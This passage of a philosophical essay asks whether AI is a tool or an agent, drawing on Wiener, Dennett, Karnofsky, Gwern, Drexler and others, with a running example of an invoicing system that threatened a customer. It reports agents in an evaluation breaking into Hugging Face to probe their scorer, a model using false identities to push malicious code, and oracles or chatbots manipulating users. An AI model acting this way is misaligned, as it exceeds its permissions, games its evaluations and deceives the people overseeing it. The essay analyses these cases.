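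Wiener thought people could probably understand such machines eventually, but perhaps only long after the machines had finished their task. A driver may hit a wall before he can react and brake. Wiener added that stopping a machine takes information as well as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, yet he falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output may go bankrupt despite having a working off switch, because he finds out six months too late that he should have used it.

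The firm with the overdue invoices was in much the same position. It could have stopped the threatening email before it went out, but nobody knew about it. The system was still the firm's delegate under the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, because the firm could have overridden it, but that power did little to protect the customer.

Wiener also warned about goals. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it after a factory accident kills his son. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might similarly win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. He thought that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

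Neither warning shows that a machine is an agent. The bottle factory is plain automation, and it ruins its owner without choosing anything. But a machine is a tool in the narrow sense only while somebody directs it, and nobody can direct a machine that is too fast to follow, even by watching it closely. A machine can therefore be neither a tool in this sense nor an agent.

Wiener himself went further and compared intelligent machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves to be clever enough to help and also completely obedient, and he thought these aims were incompatible. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. The comparison is doubtful, because slaves had wishes that conflicted with their masters', and a clever machine may have no wishes. But a master can also come to depend on an adviser whose reasoning he can't follow, and people could come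 to depend on a machine in the same way even if it has no wishes.

### Harari's knife

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI is an agent and not just another tool. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself".

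Taken literally, a knife that decided whether to make a salad or commit a murder would be choosing its own ends, which requires the strongest sense of autonomy. Harari's examples don't show autonomy of that kind. In July 2026 Infobae reported an interview in which he spoke of an armed drone that can choose its own targets, and of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by inventing a new way of playing. He also imagined giving an AI system millions of dollars and telling it to make more.

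In each of these cases, people set the machine's goal. AlphaGo found surprising moves, but its developers had built it to win at Go, and it could not have decided to let its opponent win or to play chess instead. The drone selects its own targets, but people built it as a weapon. Harari's imagined investor follows an instruction to make money.

The examples therefore show machines choosing means. That is enough to distinguish AI from a knife, which chooses nothing, and a choice of means can do as much harm as a choice of ends. Suppose someone tells a household robot to have the salad ready by seven, and it knocks over a child standing in front of the fridge. Nobody told the robot to do that, even though it wasn't trying to kill anyone. Harari could make most of his case against the tool view with examples like this one, without the decision to commit murder.

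van Biezen (2025), in *AI is not a Tool*, argues that people can no longer assume AI is a "dumb tool", because they are increasingly handing over to machines decisions that only humans used to make. This isn't enough by itself, since people also hand over decisions when they draw lots. The drone differs from a lottery because it picks a target on account of what is in front of it and what it is supposed to hit.

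Harari defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and consciousness as the ability to feel, and he thinks AI has only intelligence. Showing that a chatbot has no feelings therefore doesn't refute his argument.

### How to recognise an agent

According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), the standard definition of agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which philosophers often connect with mental states. If this connection holds, deciding whether an AI system is an agent requires first deciding whether it has a mind. Other writers have looked for tests based on what a system does.

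*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposed three conditions for being an agent, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without directly responding to an interaction, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A clock is autonomous by this definition, but it isn't interactive, so it no longer ranks above a machine that responds to its surroundings. The checkers program Wiener described, which revised its own weights between games, meets all three conditions.

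A language model is harder to classify, because its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Earlier parts of a conversation can affect what it does later, and some systems save notes for future use, but whether this changes the system's rules or only its input depends on what one counts as part of the system. Floridi and Sanders expected this kind of difficulty, and held that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the features that an observer takes into account.

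They concluded that an artificial system could be a moral agent, one that people might hold accountable. Their conditions seem too easy to meet to support that conclusion. A spam filter that tidies its own files every night and learns from the user's corrections would meet them, but hardly anyone would hold it accountable. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that the conditions don't mention goals. They add a fourth condition, normativity, which they take from Barandiaran and colleagues and understand as behaviour guided by goals. They find that systems built on large models meet the four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI, although users still set the initial goals.

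Another test is Dennett's intentional stance, in which people predict what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. They can instead predict it from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett made the label "intentional system" depend on how an observer explains what the thing does. He was willing to take the stance even towards a thermostat, which one can describe as wanting the room to be warmer and believing that closing its switch will help.

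Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, argues that attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one mechanism explains everything that a goal of 68 degrees would explain. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he contrasts the thermostat with an animal looking for food. The animal searches in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single mechanism covers just those cases. They belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

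Bennett's "unity condition" gives a good reason to describe an AI agent in terms of goals. A system collecting a debt might send a reminder, look up a new address, offer payment by instalments or threaten to sue. The model produces all of these by the same mechanism, computing each piece of text from the text before it, but it also produces recipes and love poems that way, so only the goal of getting paid distinguishes the debt collecting from the rest. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, goes further and calls the intentional stance "practically indispensable" for judging language models by their behaviour.

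Dennett's *The intentional stance* offers a reply to the objection that a goal isn't real if it exists only relative to an observer's strategy. He imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs. He thinks they would still miss something objective, the patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only from the intentional stance. An engineer who could trace every number inside a language model might miss similar patterns.

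But the test is whether the stance improves predictions, not whether it comes naturally. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by putting the user's words into ready-made questions or replying "Please go on." To his astonishment, people credited it with empathy. Anyone with a list of ELIZA's rules could have predicted its replies better than someone who believed in its empathy. Holtgrave's suspicion that people see agency where they lack knowledge therefore fits ELIZA very well.

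In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human). He calls three of the eight possible combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency. The controversial cases are individual and non-human, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask about AI. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demands of moral agency, but he leaves legal agency open, because an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it is not a moral agent.

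This is a useful warning against confusing one kind of agency with another. But the typology classifies agents without showing how to identify them, and its three dimensions can't explain why an AI agent is a better candidate for agency than a thermostat.

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, ranks technologies in six stages by how they mediate between a person and the world. First-stage tools, such as hammers and dentists' probes, extend the limbs. Second-stage tools, such as levers and pulleys, redirect a person's strength. Third-stage machines, such as cranes, have their own source of power, but an experienced operator still attends to the load rather than the controls, as a blind man feels the pavement through the tip of his cane. Fourth-stage machines, such as factory robots, follow built-in rules that people can fully explain. The fifth stage is AI based on large neural networks, which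 even experts can't fully interpret, and the sixth, still hypothetical, is conscious machines.

Vacura concludes that fifth-stage systems are tools only in the sense that trained dogs are. People train both for human purposes but can't completely predict or control them. He is probably right about many AI agents, but his stages depend largely on how a machine works inside, which doesn't reliably show how much it does on its own. A deep neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes seems to belong at the fifth stage, while a rule-based program that trades shares all day without supervision belongs at the fourth. He also calls current systems "fully unpredictable", although he says earlier that people can predict them in terms of probabilities.

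| Test | Thermostat | Chatbot answering questions | AI agent collecting debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | Interactive only | Interactive; does little between messages; adapts, if at all, within the conversation | Interactive and autonomous; adaptable if its saved notes count |
| Dennett: does treating it as having goals help to predict it? | Hardly; the switch explains everything | Somewhat, mostly in long conversations | Yes, because it pursues one goal by many routes |
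| Fourie: which kind of agency? | No serious candidate | Moral agency unlikely; legal agency controversial | The same as the chatbot |
| Vacura: which stage? | Fourth, since it has a built-in rule | Fifth | Fifth |

The first two tests separate the chatbot from the AI agent, although both may run on the same model. The difference is what people have connected the model to and how long they let it run. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a language model is an agent without saying what it has permission to do.

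### Goals that come from outside

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, first presented in June 2025, Rainer Rehak denies that any existing AI system has agency. He distinguishes agency from mere behaviour and says that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility.

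In Rehak's view, AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on two occasions because its developers deliberately built in a random element. When many programs together do something nobody foresaw, as in the 2012 high-frequency trading crashes, Rehak sees only complex randomness or error. When a system doesn't fulfil its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it, as they would any other equipment.

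Rehak accepts that AI systems resemble large technical systems more than simple tools. But companies and public authorities build or buy these systems for their own purposes, and he thinks calling a system an agent diverts attention from the organisation responsible for it. He would also replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving".

Rehak is right to worry that organisations will use machines as an excuse. Turkle's airline clerk could already hide her employer's policy behind a computer in 1980, and "our AI agent did it" would be an even better excuse. But a human assistant is an agent, and the employer may still have to answer for the assistant's mistakes. Admitting that a machine is an agent in some sense wouldn't clear its owner of responsibility either. Rehak also makes responsibility part of his definition of agency. By that definition, a machine that can't be responsible isn't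 an agent, but he can't then use its lack of agency to prove that it isn't responsible.

Not all of his other conditions exclude AI systems. A deterministic chess program still compares several moves and picks one. Managers correct their employees and owners retrain their dogs, so a system that engineers adjust isn't necessarily mere equipment. An AI agent that keeps an up-to-date list of who has paid also seems to have an internal representation of its situation, and Weizenbaum was prepared to credit even a clock with a model of the world.

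Conscious decision is a stronger condition. Vacura and Harari both think that AI isn't conscious, so if agency requires consciousness, Rehak is right about the word. People would then need another word for what the invoicing system does and a washing machine doesn't.

The claim about outside goals is less decisive than it sounds, because people and companies also act on goals that others set. The assistant who has to move the office by Friday got that goal from an employer, and Wiener's Greek slave got his tasks from a master. A company pursues purposes that its founders wrote down, yet Fourie counts it as a conventional legal agent. Rehak could answer that the assistant took the job for the wages and could have refused it. The assistant has goals besides the employer's, while the invoicing system apparently has none of its own.

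Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things are organised, have a more precise version of this reply. As Fourie explains, they hold that an agent's norms must come from its own conditions of existence. A bacterium that finds no food will die, so finding food matters to it. If the invoicing system collects no money, only the firm is worse off. Barandiaran and Almendros apply this requirement to current language models and conclude that they aren't agents. Wissuchek and Zschech also started from Barandiaran's idea of normativity, but came close to the opposite conclusion because they accept goals supplied by someone else.

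The enactivists' requirement seems appropriate for deciding whether anything can go well or badly for a machine. It is less useful to the customer who receives the threatening email and wants to know how the threat came about, because a system with nothing at stake can still have selected the threat from several ways of getting the money.

Developers also do not set a model's goals from outside as directly as someone sets a thermostat to 68 degrees. They reward some outputs over others, and the model may learn only an imitation of the purpose they had in mind, as Wiener feared. Even a system with the right goal may pursue it through further goals that nobody specified, which Fourie calls instrumental goals. He describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, created false identities and tried to persuade a person to approve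 malicious code. He treats this as anecdotal evidence, which is fair for a single test. But when a system sets itself an aim such as winning someone's trust under a false name, it becomes hard to distinguish choosing means from choosing ends.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The amount of work a model can do between human instructions has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

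METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, a failure rate few employers would tolerate in an assistant. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a system can run unattended.

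METR supplies the task, so its measurements can't show that a model chooses its own ends, but they are better evidence about its choice of means. A job that would take an expert two working days involves many small decisions, and someone who hands it over and comes back only for the result has made none of them. That person is much further from the carpenter's position than someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer.

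In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently with the main aim of understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

It is reasonable to call this a malfunction, because the agents did something OpenAI didn't want, and OpenAI had to find out what had gone wrong and fix it. Weizenbaum describes a much simpler malfunction from September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at the same moment. The error explains the loss without any need to ask what the program was trying to achieve, and correcting it should prevent a repeat.

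At Hugging Face, a failure of containment could explain how the agents were able to attack, but it wouldn't explain why so many of them worked towards the same thing. The aim of understanding the scorer does explain this, and it satisfies Bennett's condition if the agents' actions have little else in common. METR's investigators examined the agents' reasoning before describing a motive, so it would be hard to dismiss their description as the kind of ignorance Holtgrave had in mind.

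An explanation in terms of agency also leaves out where the aim came from. Training and the design of the evaluation presumably produced it together, and Rehak could point out that OpenAI was responsible for both. The aim also doesn't justify talk of malice or rebellion, the language Huahai objected to. Fourie's categories don't fit the case easily either. About 700 cooperating agents look more like a collective than an individual, but his main examples of non-human collectives are companies and states, which are made up of people.

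The two explanations are compatible. Wiener's war machine would achieve its goal by winning on points while failing the country that built it. But an engineer who thinks only of a malfunction will close the gap that the agents got through, while one who also thinks of the agents as pursuing a goal will expect the next agents to look for another gap, and will want to know what made the scorer worth investigating.

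## Whether AI can be built and kept as a tool

An engineer who expects AI agents to look for gaps in their restrictions could strengthen those restrictions, or could build systems that only give answers and leave people to act on them. Whether AI is a tool would then depend partly on how people choose to design it. Software designers argued about a milder version of this choice in the 1990s, over programs that recommended films and sold second-hand CDs.

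### The piano and the butler

In 1982 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which users point at things on the screen, act in small steps they can undo, and see the effect of each step immediately. In 1997 he defended this approach in two public debates against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who was building programs to act on people's behalf. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

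Shneiderman's best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. Each was a point, placed by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart showed at a glance that many cases had taken much longer. It also showed unexpected yellow lines, which his team took for a bug. Clicking on the points revealed that these offenders came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same drug charge, because the police had carried out drug raids. Nobody had asked about raids, and Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything a person can notice in a tenth of a second.

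An AI system of 2026 might well notice such a cluster by itself. But Shneiderman preferred direct manipulation mainly because people who understand what they see, and can predict what the software will do, are willing to take responsibility for their decisions.

Maes wanted software that had information about its user's habits, acted without being prompted, and kept running while the user did something else. Her group's Kasbah system let people create agents to trade for them. A student could tell one to sell a U2 album, start at $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out until the end of two months was near. She thought people would need agents because the web was too large and changeable to display on a screen, and because anyone with too much to do eventually has to delegate.

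Better displays don't remove the wish to delegate. Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't use it, because she didn't want to bother with fixing cars. She was content to give up control over the details of a repair as long as the mechanic did a reasonable job. She also insisted that users understand what an agent does and be able to take back control. Shneiderman joked that he might have written her last slide himself, and he accepted programs that adapt "below the table", as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture while the driver just presses the pedal.

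Maes and Shneiderman were also thinking about different risks. Maes said she had deliberately chosen tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm. Shneiderman pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped them. Maes's case for delegation is therefore a good one for letting a system sell a CD, but a much weaker one for letting it threaten customers with legal action.

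Dan Bricklin, who helped create VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, agreed with Shneiderman. In *Tools*, he contrasts the popular idea of the computer as a robot butler with that of a tool more like a screwdriver or a piano. He was responding to Microsoft's Kai-Fu Lee, who dreamed that the computer of the future would be an assistant. Bricklin found this strange, since nobody asks for the next generation of cars to be like chauffeurs. *The "Computer as Assistant" Fallacy* (2001) quotes a passage in which he adds that learning to use tools "is part of being human".

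The car was a poor example because many people did want one that drives itself, and in some cities they can now hail one. Bricklin later gave a better reason. According to *Bricklin on tools* (2009), he realised that he didn't mind a program showing him only what he wanted to read, but he objected to its lack of transparency. He compared such programs to ministries in secretive countries that tell citizens everything is fine and ask for their trust. This objection applies to a piano with a hidden fault but not to a butler who explains his choices.

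An essay on the website Fourmilab attributes the preference for tools to the do-it-yourself tradition in which programmers grew up. They feel that telling somebody else to do a job is somehow wrong, so they build "power tools, not robot carpenters". If this is right, the preference was likely to weaken once people outside that tradition became the main customers.

### The route planner and the driverless car

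The same choice came up in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of AI surpassing human intelligence. His second objection, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI.

*Tools versus agents* sets out his two definitions. Both kinds of AI begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. Agent AI then carries out that action, while tool AI summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

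Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. A driverless car could do the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky saw no reason for Google Maps to trick anyone, because it isn't designed to get the driver to comply. He believed that most software could either display its results or act on them. IBM's Watson, which answered questions on *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

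Karnofsky's "tool" is not quite a tool in the narrow sense, because nobody guides Google Maps while it compares routes the way a carpenter guides a saw. But the driver decides whether to act on the result, which is the part of control that matters most when a machine's choice could hurt someone. In tool mode, the invoicing system would have given the employee a list of proposed letters with a reason for each, so she could have seen the threat before it reached the customer.

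Tool mode also gives people a chance to reject a terrible idea. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and keep everyone young. An agent might carry out either plan, but a person who read both first would easily choose the second.

### Plans that people can't check

Real plans would rarely be so easy to judge. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky with a series of objections. He denied that tool AI was obviously safe or that it would let anyone avoid the hard problems, though he didn't deny that it might turn out to be the best approach.

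His first objection was to Karnofsky's sketch of a program that examines every possible action and reports the best. No program can do this for hard problems, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to take shortcuts, and the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. To beat people at difficult problems, it might also have to invent new methods, as people did to prove that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. It would then be doing original research, and its designers would need to understand how it searched whether or not it was allowed to act.

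The planner must then explain its answer. If it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, the true reason may be a calculation too long for anyone to follow. The person in charge must either trust the answer without understanding it or give up the benefit.

Designers could respond by requiring explanations that people understand, but the program would then need a way to measure how good an explanation is. If it selects explanations that lead to good results, it may say something false because people act better when they believe it. If it selects for accurate predictions, it may choose ones that come true only because it made them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter on Karnofsky's post, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies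 by suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The example is far-fetched, but the worry applies to ordinary chatbots. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a program that doesn't maximise anything about its user. But a language model may learn to please its raters by sounding more certain than it should, even if it can't send emails or take other actions.

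Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses similar problems in an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated) summarises them. An oracle might manipulate people into asking it easier questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Bostrom also thought that a system would find dangerously creative plans only once it was capable enough, so years of harmless answers from weaker systems would be little evidence that stronger ones were safe.

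Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. Bostrom accepts this general point too. A programmer can often test code that she couldn't have written, and a mathematician can have a computer verify each step of a formal proof. The case for tool AI is most convincing for problems like these, and least convincing where the only real test of a plan is to carry it out.

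### Why people might prefer agents

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without getting a user's permission each time, and factories use robots instead of bracelets whose blinking lights tell workers how to move. Gwern argued that even if tool AI were safe, people wouldn't stick with it, because agents are more useful and learn better.

His economic argument starts from the time people take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system's decisions, no improvement in the program can make the system more than twice as fast. The invoicing firm would face the same pressure. If its system writes a letter in ten seconds and the employee takes two minutes to check it, making the system instantaneous would save about 8% of the time, while removing the employee would make the process thirteen times as fast.

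People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. The human players now mostly prepare opening moves in advance.

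Finally, customers usually don't want advice. As Gwern puts it, they want to be at their destination without having driven there. Maes makes much the same point about her car.

These are good reasons to expect pressure towards agents, but their strength depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. Chess has clear rules and quick results, and a bad move doesn't hurt bystanders. A firm that saves two minutes on every letter may lose far more if one of them leads to a lawsuit. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure will always be there.

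Gwern's argument about learning is more original. A system that can choose what to examine will usually learn more from the same effort than one that can't. Researchers who review a medical trial's results as they come in, for example, can sometimes stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Neural networks also do better when they can focus on the most informative part of a picture or pick the examples they train on. Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, and concludes that the most intelligent systems will be agents.

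He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back. In debt collecting, it might get some of that data by sending letters it should not have sent.

The argument about learning also relies on too broad a sense of "action", one that covers choices as different as which part of a picture to look at and whether to email a customer. A laboratory could let a system select its own training examples without letting it affect anything outside the laboratory. The need to learn is therefore a reason to let systems make choices internally, but not much of a reason to let them email customers or spend money.

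Gwern would reply that there is no firm boundary between inside and outside. Drivers act on directions from Google Maps, which changes the traffic it predicts. If every driver takes the route that looks quickest for them, the whole area may slow down. This is a difficulty for Karnofsky's favourite example, because each driver can ignore the advice but can't control what happens when a hundred thousand others follow it.

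### Bounded services and a scientist without goals

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a way to get most of the usefulness of agents without building one powerful agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others could help develop new services. Together they could do almost anything a general intelligence could, but no single system would have broad, long-term goals of its own.

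The firm could arrange its debt collection this way. One service would match payments to invoices, a second would draft letters, and a third would compare each draft with the accounts. None would have the job of getting the money by whatever means worked. The checking service might well have caught the threat, because its task would be to find mistakes rather than to get the letters sent.

Drexler showed that great ability doesn't logically require a single agent, though many earlier writers had more or less assumed it did. It is less clear that people will keep AI services separate. Someone has to pass work from one service to the next, and a firm that wants to save time will automate that too. If a service that drafts requests for payment can also answer replies, look up the customer and try again until the money arrives, the services together may behave very much like the agent they were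 meant to replace.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Unlike a chatbot, the Scientist AI would treat a sentence written by a person as evidence, so instead of repeating the sentence, it might try to explain why someone wrote it.

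This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a system that doesn't aim to affect its reader has no reason to manipulate them. But it was only a research plan, and removing goals completely from a very capable model may be difficult. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. The idea is practical, and by proposing it they acknowledge that other people will go on building agents.

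### A person at the helm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and limits on what a system can access as forms of control, so a person need not approve every step. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

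They also answer Gwern's economic argument. Businesses dislike systems that behave unpredictably, so the market should often favour AI that people can control. New inventions also spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and that delay leaves time to learn from mistakes.

However, market pressure only discourages mistakes that cost the firm itself money. The invoicing firm saved its employee's time, while the customer was left worrying about a legal threat. If few customers complain, the firm may conclude that a careless system saves it money. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on laws, insurers and courts making firms pay for harm to other people.

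Margaryan defends human control on more philosophical grounds. She distinguishes between seeing AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool. The competitor view, she says, takes agency from people and gives it to machines, or in effect to those who design and control them. The collaborator view treats people and machines as partners, but collaboration requires parties of similar status who can act intentionally and bear responsibility. She prefers the tool view, which keeps the person in control, because agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which current machines lack.

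Margaryan's criticism of the word "collaborator" is fair, since a chatbot doesn't share the blame when a joint project fails. But even if AI systems lack human agency, it doesn't follow that a human controls them. A runaway lorry has no forethought, and it may also have no driver. Margaryan's definition identifies who should be in control of an AI system, but those people still need a way to stop it and enough time to do so.

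### Training a model to call itself a tool

A developer can also make a model talk like a tool by training it to deny that it has any opinions or preferences. In *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself — And to Us?* (2026), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple explained why he thinks this is a mistake.

Dalrymple says OpenAI trained its GPT models to seem like tools, while Anthropic trained Claude to be a good person. He thinks a model as capable as GPT-5.2 must have developed opinions of its own, so training it to claim it has none teaches it to lie. He argues that a model that learns to lie about itself will be less trustworthy in general. He adds that a system with moral values might refuse to be used for harm, which a tool can't do. He also worries that people who regard a chatbot as a tool will believe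 it too readily, because they know a calculator doesn't lie.

The argument depends on whether the model has the states it denies. In a modest sense it may, because a model that denies having any leanings may still show the political leanings that Röttger and colleagues found. Showing that an inner life lies behind those leanings is much harder, and Dalrymple admits that he has no scientific evidence to settle the question.

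His own experience shows why this is difficult. In late 2024, chatbots seemed to work out that he studied AI safety and began trying to persuade him that they had developed "genuine care". He considered three explanations: they were trying to keep him talking, they were trying to win his trust so that people would give them more power, or they were telling the truth. He leans towards the last, but he could judge only by their behaviour, and a sufficiently good actor would say the same things. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction about machines with feelings, which they could be imitating.

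If nobody knows what a model's inner states are, training it to claim an inner life could teach it to misreport those states as easily as training it to deny one. A developer who wanted honesty could reward the model for describing tendencies that researchers have measured and for saying that the rest is unknown. Dalrymple opposes giving AI systems rights, and thinks that issue should be kept separate from the question of what they are like inside.

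How a model describes itself is also a poor guide to how much control people have over it. A model that calls itself a mere tool may have full access to a company's email, while one with a warm personality and firm moral views may only be able to reply in a chat window. For people who want to use AI as a tool, a model's access matters more than its personality.

### What companies bought

Karnofsky thought tool AI should be the "default picture" of how very general AI would work. For some years, events fit his view better than his critics' views. The first widely used language models could write an essay, explain a contract or fix a program, but only in a chat window. They did this without being agents, though many people had expected such broad ability to require one.

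Companies then built AI agents around the same kind of model, with relatively little effort. Karnofsky had pointed out that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and so can switch an agent into tool mode. The same separation makes it just as easy for them to turn a tool into an agent.

Adoption since then has gone roughly as Gwern predicted. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. A firm can count as using agents even if its staff approve everything the agents do, so the figures don't show how often agents act without human approval.

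According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research agents still needed a person to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. On tasks of this length, human involvement doesn't yet seem to worsen performance as it came to do in chess. The evidence so far gives much stronger support to Gwern's claim that firms would want agents than to his claim that people would have little left to contribute.

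It also doesn't show that firms had no alternative. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the market for software tools at about a trillion dollars, then told his audience that AI "is not a tool" but work. A company that sells AI workers can hope for a share of what its customers spend on wages, which is far more. This is a good commercial reason to sell agents, but it doesn't make them technically necessary. The invoicing product could have saved its letters as drafts with the same model inside it.

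Drafts help only if somebody reads them properly. Gwern notes that the more people trust a system, the less they check it. Reading 400 letters at two minutes each would also take the employee more than thirteen hours, so she would probably approve most of them unread. She might do better with a display like Shneiderman's that placed each letter by the amount owed and coloured it by the severity of its wording. A legal threat to a customer who owed nothing would stand out as clearly as the drug raids did. But if the firm had failed to record a customer's payment, the letter demanding it would look like all the others, and she would find the mistake only by checking the accounts against the bank statement.

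## Who is morally responsible for what the machine does

An employee who approves 400 letters without reading them has still approved them. When it comes out that one threatened a customer who had already paid, her manager will probably ask her about it first. She could answer that the AI system wrote the letter.

The employee and her manager may mean different things by "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses four senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The invoicing system is causally responsible for the threat because it wrote the words that upset the customer. The employee has role responsibility because collecting debts is her job. The firm has liability responsibility if it must pay compensation. Anyone who can understand what the rules require, think about what to do and act on the result has capacity responsibility,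 as most adults do and small children don't. Someone who says an AI system was responsible for a mistake may be right that it caused the mistake, but that doesn't mean the system deserves blame.

### Control and knowledge

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts, or should have known them. A man who faints and knocks over a vase has no control. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has control but doesn't know the drug is wrong. She may still be to blame if she could easily have noticed the mistake.

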